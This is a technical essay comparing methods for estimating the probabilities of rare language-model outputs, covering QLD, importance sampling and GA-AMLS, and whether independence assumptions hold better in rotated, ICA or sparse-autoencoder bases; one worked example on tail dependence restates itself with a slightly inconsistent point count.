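Wu and Hilton tested transformers with one, two and four layers, whose activation vectors have 512 coordinates. They used eight input distributions, including strings of hexadecimal characters, Python tokens that end with a colon, and random English words. In all eight, tokens at different positions are independent. For each model and distribution, they picked 256 target tokens at random from those whose probabilities fell in the chosen range, and estimated the true probabilities from 2³² (about 4.3 billion) runs.

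"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares QLD with two forms of importance sampling. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) raises the probability of input tokens that, to a linear approximation, increase the target's logit. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can exploit interactions between tokens. Gaussian Logit Difference, a simpler extrapolation method than QLD, fits a Gaussian to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit.

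The error measure was the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability q and an estimate p, it is

q/p − ln(q/p) − 1.

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. To avoid infinite losses, Wu and Hilton first replaced each method's estimate x with axᶜ + b, where they fitted a, b and c using the true probabilities of the other targets.

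Both forms of importance sampling did better than QLD, which did better than Gaussian Logit Difference. The Gaussian method was barely better than guessing the best constant. Of the two importance samplers, ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS did better on the larger ones. ARC attributes this to larger models being harder to approximate as linear functions.

This ranking depends on the fitted curve. A method whose estimates are always 1,000 times too high would get a perfect score, since the curve can divide them by 1,000. A positive b also helps a method that returns zero, by making its estimate positive. In practice, people who need the estimate don't have the true probabilities required to fit the curve.

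### The ranking without the fitted curve

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison on the same models and distributions without this adjustment. They also fixed a bug in the public code for QLD that made the search for the shortest vector wrongly reject some vectors close to the boundary of S. The fix improved QLD's results.

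They introduced a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero. In its roughly symmetric form, an estimate that is m times too high or too low has a loss of about 2(√m + 1/√m − 2). The table shows the average losses, including those of their method, GA-AMLS.

| Model | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 456 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 layers | 453 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 layers | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 |

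QLD now beats both importance samplers on every model, because the samplers often find no input that produces the target and return an estimate of zero. The two studies differ in the bug fix as well as the scoring, so the scoring may not explain the whole reversal. The second ranking is more relevant to someone who doesn't have the true probabilities.

QLD's raw estimates are still poor. Their average loss of 67 is what a method would get if every estimate were about 1,270 times too high. The errors are largest for the rarest targets. In the one-layer model, QLD's loss is 14 for targets with probabilities above about 5 × 10⁻⁷, equivalent to a constant factor of 83. For targets with probabilities between about 1 and 5 in a billion, the loss is 139, equivalent to a factor of about 5,000. The true probabilities of these rare targets are uncertain by up to about 50%, which is tiny compared with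 QLD's errors.

QLD's errors are mostly overestimates, which can be an advantage. When Parulekar and Liu penalized underestimates more heavily, QLD had a lower average loss than GA-AMLS in all three models. QLD is also much faster. On the two-layer model, it took 1.3 seconds per target and GA-AMLS took 408 seconds, not counting the time to sample a set of activations that both methods reuse.

Other recent work improves the sampling and doesn't assume independence. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. For most prompts, estimates from 1,000 importance samples agreed well with estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples.

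### Where the two parts depend on each other

Wu and Hilton found that QLD's loss levelled off as the number of samples grew, and they attributed this to the independence assumption. Repeated runs by Parulekar and Liu support this. QLD gave nearly the same estimate for a given target each time, but its error varied greatly between targets, so sampling noise can't be the main source of error.

Parulekar and Liu suspect that the cause is the heavy tails of the activations, in which a few coordinates sometimes take extreme values. Whitening equalizes the variances but doesn't remove these extremes. Dependence in the tails can cause an overestimate, as in the following example. Let s be the coordinate along d and r the only other coordinate. Half the time both are 0, and otherwise (s, r) is equally likely to be any of the four points (±√2, ±√2). Both coordinates have variance 1 and they are uncorrelated,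 so whitening changes nothing. Suppose the model outputs the target if s − r ≥ 1 and s + r ≥ 1. None of the possible points meets both conditions, so the true probability is 0, but treating s and r as independent gives an estimate of 1/8, because it allows s = √2 with r = 0.

None of the five points satisfies both conditions, so the true probability is 0. But s equals √2 a quarter of the time and r equals 0 half the time. QLD treats them as independent, so it assigns probability 1/8 to the combination (√2, 0), which satisfies both conditions, and its estimate is 1/8. In the real distribution, a large s always comes with an r large enough to let a rival win.

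QLD can also miss independence that is present in the original neurons. Suppose x and y are independent fair coin flips, each +1 or −1, and the target wins if both are at least 1/2. The true probability is 1/4, and presuming x and y independent gives exactly that. The shortest vector in the winning region is (1/2, 1/2), so QLD splits (x, y) into a part along the diagonal and a part perpendicular to it, and presumes the two parts independent. The target wins only if the diagonal part is large enough, which has probability 1/4, and the perpendicular part is 0, which has probability 1/2. QLD therefore gives 1/8, half the true value, and it gives the same estimate in every linear basis.

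LayerNorm rules out exact independence in real models. Before applying its learned gains, it scales every vector to essentially the same length, so the vectors lie on a sphere, which the gains can stretch into an ellipsoid. If a and b were independent, every pairing of their values would lie on that surface. But varying a with b fixed traces a straight line in the direction of d, which crosses the surface at most twice, so a could take at most two values. In 512 dimensions the resulting dependence may be slight, and it probably doesn't explain errors by a factor of hundreds.

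Because d depends on the target, each token has its own split and its own set of synthetic activations, so the estimates for all the tokens may not add up to 1, although the true probabilities do. This conflicts with linearity, one of the conditions that Christiano and colleagues place on a heuristic estimator. Using a single split for all the targets would avoid the conflict, but for most targets the split would no longer follow the direction in which that target is most likely to be the model's output.

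### When every whitened coordinate is independent

Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS) replaces the recombination of samples with an explicit distribution over whitened activations. It simulates 2,000 activations and moves them toward a rare target in stages. At each stage it keeps the 40% that come closest to producing the target, copies them to get back to 2,000, and moves the copies at random without letting them fall below that stage's cutoff. The estimated probability is the product of the fractions kept, so a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 stages.

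Parulekar and Liu model all 512 whitened coordinates as independent and give each a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. This makes the estimate depend on the choice of axes, which QLD avoids. By the Herschel–Maxwell theorem, only a Gaussian both has independent coordinates and is unchanged by rotation. With two coordinates and the tails Parulekar and Liu chose, the density at (10, 0) is 191 times the density at (7.07, 7.07), although both points are 10 units from the centre. Two equally valid whitening matrices can therefore give different estimates. Such a method needs a further rule, such as independent component analysis, to fix the rotation.

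A Gaussian would remove the dependence on the rotation but fits the tails badly. Parulekar and Liu tested 12 targets in the two-layer model on the hexadecimal inputs. With a Gaussian, 11 of the estimates were at least 1,000 times too low, compared with one for independent Student-t coordinates. They also tried a joint Student-t distribution, in which all the coordinates tend to be extreme together. Its density depends only on the distance from the centre, so rotations don't affect it, and none of its 12 estimates was 1,000 times too low. The two Student-t versions differ by only one target in this count, so the test is much stronger evidence for heavy tails than for coordinates being extreme together.

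## Choosing a basis in which independence holds better

QLD chooses a single direction for each target token. An estimator could instead learn a full set of axes from a layer's activations, chosen so that the presumption of independence causes less error. However, specifying this rotation takes about as many numbers as storing the full covariance matrix.

### Beyond zero correlation

Correlations are easy to remove with principal component analysis (PCA), which rotates to axes along which Σ is diagonal. Rescaling every coordinate to variance 1 then completes the whitening but, as in QLD, leaves a rotation undetermined. The choice of rotation matters unless the distribution is Gaussian.

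Let s and t be independent variables, each uniform between −√3 and √3, so that both have mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives u = (s + t)/√2 and v = (t − s)/√2, which are uncorrelated and also have variance 1. Their product is (t² − s²)/2. The mean of s⁴ is 9/5, so the mean of u²v² is

(1.8 − 2 + 1.8)/4 = 0.4.

If u and v were independent, it would be 1 × 1 = 1. The pair (u, v) fills a square standing on one corner, so when u is near its largest value, v has to be near zero.

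Suppose the next neuron computes ReLU(u + v). Since u + v = √2 t, the true mean is √6/4 = 0.612. An estimator that uses the exact distributions of u and v but assumes they are independent gives 0.572. The same method applied to s and t gives 0.612. Diagonal propagation gives 0.564 in both bases because it replaces every coordinate with a Gaussian. So once the activations are white, a better rotation helps only an estimator that keeps more than means and variances.

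Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, points out that PCA can impose independence only up to second order. Independent component analysis (ICA) is meant to achieve full independence. Its model is x = As, where x is the observed vector, the entries of s are independent sources, and A is an unknown invertible matrix. The goal is to recover s from x alone. If at most one source is Gaussian, s is unique except for the order and scale of its entries.

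Comon proved this with the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. According to that theorem, if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, every variable that appears in both sums is Gaussian. Bernstein's result about the 45-degree rotation is a special case. Suppose y = Cs is another set of independent coordinates, with C invertible. Any source that appears in two of the y's must be Gaussian, and at most one source is Gaussian, so those two y's have only that source in common. Their covariance is then the source's variance times its two weights, which isn't zero, so they can't be independent. Each source therefore appears in exactly one of the y's, and C only reorders and rescales the sources.

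*A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation* gives a simpler proof based on the second derivatives of the log density. If the coordinates are independent, the log density is a sum of functions of one coordinate each, so every mixed second derivative is zero.

The theorem fails for two Gaussian sources because rotating independent Gaussians of equal variance does not change their joint distribution. Cardoso (2020) illustrates this with scatter plots, which look the same after rotation for Gaussian variables but not for uniform ones. Many ICA algorithms whiten the data and then search for the rotation that makes the coordinates least Gaussian, since mixtures of sources tend to be closer to Gaussian than the sources themselves. In the example, s and t have a kurtosis of 1.8, while u and v have 2.4, which is closer to the Gaussian value of 3.

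When independent components exist, they don't depend on the linear basis in which a network stores its activations. Replacing x with Bx leaves the sources unchanged and changes the mixing matrix from A to BA. The theorem also strengthens the earlier argument about rotating ReLU outputs, because it implies that if a layer's neurons were independent, no other linear basis would have independent coordinates, apart from reorderings and rescalings of the neurons.

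A trained layer may not have independent components in any basis. Suppose (x, y) is uniformly distributed on a circle of radius √2. Both coordinates have variance 1 and they are uncorrelated, but the mean of x²y² is 0.5, whereas independence would make it 1. Rotating the axes leaves the distribution unchanged, so ICA cannot find a better rotation, and no choice of axes makes the coordinates independent.

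### Mean-field inference in rotated axes

A closely related problem arises in Bayesian inference, where the posterior distribution p often has a formula but is hard to average over. Mean-field variational inference replaces p with q, the distribution with independent coordinates that minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to p. This divergence heavily penalizes q for putting probability where p has little, so q tends to be too narrow. Gast and Roth measured the divergence in the opposite direction, from p to q, which preserves each variance.

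For the two correlated neurons from earlier, with variance 1 and correlation 0.8, the mean-field fit gives each neuron a variance of only 0.36. After a 45-degree rotation the coordinates are independent and the fit is exact.

Chen and Liu (2025), in *Rotated Mean-Field Variational Inference and Iterative Gaussianization*, propose a quick way to find a good rotation. Trying out rotations directly would mean solving a full mean-field problem for each one. Their method instead needs only the score, which is the gradient of log p:

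1. Draw points x from a standard Gaussian.
2. At each point, compute the relative score, ∇log p(x) + x. This is the difference between the slope of log p and the slope of the log density of the standard Gaussian.
3. Average the matrix x(∇log p(x) + x)ᵀ over the points to get a matrix H.
4. Use the eigenvectors of H as the new axes.

Chen and Liu start from the standard Gaussian and consider how quickly small adjustments to the separate coordinates can bring it closer to p. They expand this rate in Hermite polynomials. The first term doesn't depend on the rotation R, and the next is the sum of the squared diagonal entries of RHRᵀ. A rotation preserves the sum of all the squared entries, so the diagonal sum is largest when the off-diagonal entries are zero, which happens when the coordinate axes are eigenvectors of H.

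If p is Gaussian with mean 0 and covariance Σ, then H = I − Σ⁻¹, which has the same eigenvectors as Σ, so the method chooses the PCA axes. It can also find independent coordinates that aren't Gaussian, but only if they have different eigenvalues. If p consists of two independent variables with the same distribution, rotated by an unknown angle, then H is a multiple of the identity and gives no information about the angle, even when ICA could recover it. Chen and Liu suggest using a random rotation or higher-order terms in such cases, but finding the best rotation for those terms is NP-hard in general.

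They tested the method on 12 standard posteriors with 2 to 8 dimensions and measured the error by maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets of samples. The average error was 0.169 in the original axes and 0.044 in the chosen ones. The largest drop was from 0.399 to 0.032. On two posteriors the error rose, from 0.010 to 0.015 and from 0.016 to 0.036, although the quantity that the fit maximizes was no lower on either. The smaller rise is well within the variation between repeated runs.

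In a regression problem with 503 dimensions, a long sampling run gave one parameter a posterior standard deviation of 0.09. The rotated method gave 0.07, and a Gaussian approximation that kept the full covariance of the three main parameters but treated the other 500 as independent gave 0.05.

Chen and Liu also repeat the procedure, transforming the target after each fit and choosing a new rotation. They prove that the process can stall only at a standard Gaussian, because every other distribution has rotations in which a mean-field fit improves the approximation. This resembles the Herschel–Maxwell theorem. But with random rotations, the approximation may improve very slowly. For a Gaussian target in d dimensions whose largest variance is χ times its smallest, they prove that the expected divergence falls by at least a fraction 2/((d + 2)χ²) per step. With 256 dimensions and χ = 2, this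 guaranteed reduction is about 0.2%.

These results are good evidence that choosing the axes can greatly improve an independence approximation, but they don't transfer directly to a neural network. Chen and Liu can evaluate the score of p at any point, while the activations of a hidden layer usually have no known density. An estimator could use the eigenvectors of Σ instead, but once it has Σ, it can propagate Σ itself. Chen and Liu also measure how well the approximation fits a whole distribution, not the error in a network's average output.

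### Dictionaries with more directions than coordinates

Researchers already learn new coordinates for language models, for a different purpose. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction stands for one feature, a property of the input that a person can recognize. The encoder computes a coefficient for every direction, most of them zero, and the decoder adds up the directions multiplied by their coefficients. The TopK version keeps only the k largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) used 8,192 directions for a residual stream of 512 coordinates.

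The argument for using such a dictionary in an estimator is that a network may represent more features than it has neurons. Each neuron then responds to several features, and neurons that share a feature are correlated even if the features are independent.

Suppose three independent features f₁, f₂ and f₃ each equal 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. One neuron computes a = f₁ + f₂ and another computes b = f₁ + f₃, so their correlation is 0.5. The next neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 2). It is active only when f₁ is 1, in which case it equals f₂ + f₃, so its true mean is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. An estimator that uses the exact distributions of a and b but assumes they are independent gets 0.0038, about five times too low. An estimator that assumes the features are independent gets the correct mean.

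Three features can't always be recovered from two activations. If a and b are both 1, either f₁ alone is active or f₂ and f₃ both are. f₁ alone is nine times as likely, so a sparse code uses f₁, which makes the coefficients dependent. The second and third coefficients are both 1 with probability 0.001, but if they were independent the probability would be about 0.008. The resulting error is small in this example, because treating the three coefficients as independent still gives 0.0198 for the next neuron. Sparse coordinates can therefore be useful even if they aren't exactly independent.

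A dictionary differs from a rotation in ways that matter to an estimator. It only approximates the activations. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), a TopK autoencoder with k = 64 accounted for 89% of the variance of GPT-2's activations, so the estimator would need a separate description of the remaining 11%. The estimator would also have to find the distribution of the coefficients, either by running the model on samples or by propagating statistics through the encoder. TopK makes propagation difficult because whether one coefficient survives depends on all the others.

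The fixed number of active coefficients also creates a dependence that is hard to detect in any single pair. Suppose exactly 64 of 8,192 coefficients are active at a time, and each is active equally often. The average correlation between two of them being active is about −0.0001. If they were independent, the number of active coefficients would have a standard deviation of about 8, but it is always 64. For a neuron that sums many coefficients, these tiny correlations could add up to a large error in an estimate that assumes independence.

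Related meanings also make directions dependent. If one direction represents dogs and another greyhounds, the greyhound direction should be active only when the dog direction is. If the dog direction is active with probability 0.01 and the greyhound direction with probability 0.001, the two would be active together a hundred times as often as independence predicts. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes earlier findings of the opposite pattern, which also violates independence. A general direction, such as one for words beginning with L, may stay inactive on a specific word like "lion" that has its own direction.

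In the most relevant measurement, Lim and colleagues correlated the activations of each reproducible direction with those of its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary, and the median was at most 0.03. This is somewhat encouraging, but low correlation is weak evidence of independence when features are rare. For example, two features that are each active 1% of the time and never coincide have a correlation of only −0.01.

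### A new dependence on the random seed

Rotating the activations doesn't change how well a sparse autoencoder can do. Its objective depends on the length of the reconstruction error, which a rotation preserves, and the encoder and decoder can rotate along with the data. The best dictionaries therefore don't depend on the axes in which the model stores its activations. (Stretching an axis does matter, because it makes errors in that direction count for more.) But training starts from a random point, and different starting points lead to different dictionaries. An estimator that assumes the coefficients are independent may then give a different estimate for each dictionary.

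Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired the directions in the two autoencoders to maximize total similarity. They counted a direction as shared if it had the same partner in both the encoder and the decoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Later studies compared only the decoders and used more runs.

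| Study | Model | Directions | Requirement | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Match in one other run | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | Match in one other run | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Match in at least 95% of 95 other runs | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M | 8,192 | Match in both of two other runs | 64% |

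The rows aren't directly comparable because the models and criteria differ. Within one model, Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlapped less. More training helps, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of directions that almost never reappear levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Matched directions can still differ considerably. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, the same as the rotation that made the two uniform variables dependent. Most matches are probably much closer. When Lim and colleagues compared matched directions on the same text, the median correlation between their activations was 0.90.

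Stability depends heavily on the type of autoencoder. In the GPT-2 experiments, 81% of directions were stable with an older design that applies ReLU and penalizes the sum of the coefficients, compared with 52% for TopK at similar sparsity, though the older design explained less of the variance (83% versus 89%). Raising k can also sharply reduce stability. Lim and colleagues found that the stable share fell from 64% at k = 64 to 56% at k = 128 and 3% at k = 256. At k = 256, only about a fifth of the directions were active often enough to study.

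Some methods are designed to make dictionaries from different seeds agree. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports better agreement on Gemma 2 2B, with a dictionary of 65,000 directions. It also attributes the apparent stability of another method, archetypal autoencoders, to runs that shared an initialization. Seed dependence occurs outside language models too. In *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve physical equations, matched directions from different seeds had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35.

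The uniqueness theorem for ICA doesn't apply here, because it assumes an invertible matrix, and a dictionary with more directions than coordinates has no inverse. Gerasimov and colleagues offer a more specific explanation for the instability, which is that each run may produce a different basis for the same region. The unstable directions of different runs rarely match one by one, but together they span nearly the same subspaces.

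They tested this idea on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Autoencoders with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, while the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable directions, but not that it produces all the unstable directions in GPT-2.

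If the explanation is right, an estimator could avoid choosing a basis within each such subspace by keeping the full joint distribution, or at least the full covariance, inside the subspace and presuming independence only between subspaces. The estimate would then not depend on which directions a particular seed produced inside the subspace. Frey and Hinton suggested a similar compromise for groups of hidden variables.

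Leaving out the unstable directions would be simpler and might do little harm to estimates of ordinary averages. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable directions changed the reconstruction and the model's loss much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable directions. Leaving them out would be riskier for estimates of rare outputs, because a direction that hardly affects the average loss could still determine whether a one-in-a-million event happens. The unstable directions are active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones.

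### Can one basis serve a whole layer?

A layer may have no single best set of directions, although everything so far assumes that one exists, even if it is hard to find through training. For example, a model might represent a thousand animals in a fifty-dimensional subspace, with one axis for each of fifty attributes such as size and furriness. We can write an activation as a sum of animal directions or as a sum of attribute directions, but adding the two sums would count everything twice.

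Some parts of the next layer might look up facts about elephants, while others use an object's size, whether it is an elephant or a house. The elephant circuit is simple in terms of animals, but in terms of attributes it combines fifty inputs. The size circuit is instead simple in terms of attributes, and describing it in terms of animals would take a thousand small inputs. Both circuits can read from the same layer, so neither description is simple for all the neurons that follow.

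Treating the attributes as the real units, and an elephant as only a common combination of them, doesn't help an estimator much. Animals have typical combinations of attributes, so size and furriness are correlated, and a neuron that detects elephants depends on those correlations. Fully independent coordinates, if they existed, would work for every neuron in the next layer. But when every available basis is only approximately independent, the best one can depend on which neuron we want to estimate, just as QLD's direction depends on the target.

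Making the dictionary larger can also make its directions less independent. Suppose a model represents shapes that are red, blue or green, and are circles, triangles or squares, with all nine combinations equally likely. A dictionary with six directions, one for each colour and each shape, can describe every combination. Every colour is independent of every shape, although two colours never occur together. A larger dictionary might learn nine directions, one for each combination. Exactly one of the nine is active at a time, so any two of them are dependent. In the limit, a dictionary could have one direction for each training example, which would reconstruct the data perfectly without showing any of its structure.

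Some of what a network computes may also have no direction of its own. A chess program may reliably choose one move over another because of many small calculations, with no single direction that represents the better move. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to understand a model by listing its features, but less so for an estimator, whose coordinates don't need to mean anything to a person. Still, if a dependence between activations comes from many such calculations, a small set of directions may not be able to capture it.

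### The missing measurement

Nobody appears to have published a study that directly compares the error of an independence-based estimate in a learned basis with its error in the neuron basis. Studies of sparse autoencoders measure how well the dictionary reconstructs activations, how much the reconstruction changes the model's loss, how easy the directions are to interpret, and how often they reappear. A dictionary could do well on all four measures even if its coefficients were strongly dependent. Wu and Hilton tested a learned direction, but they didn't compare QLD with the same recombination along the neuron axes.

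The experiment seems feasible. For one trained layer, it would estimate the mean outputs of the next layer's neurons in several bases, such as the neuron basis, a random rotation, the PCA axes, the ICA axes and a sparse dictionary. Each estimate would use the exact distribution of every coordinate, measured on the same samples, so that errors came only from assuming independence. A fair comparison would also give each method the same total storage for its basis and statistics, and refit the sparse dictionary with several seeds to see how much the estimates differ.
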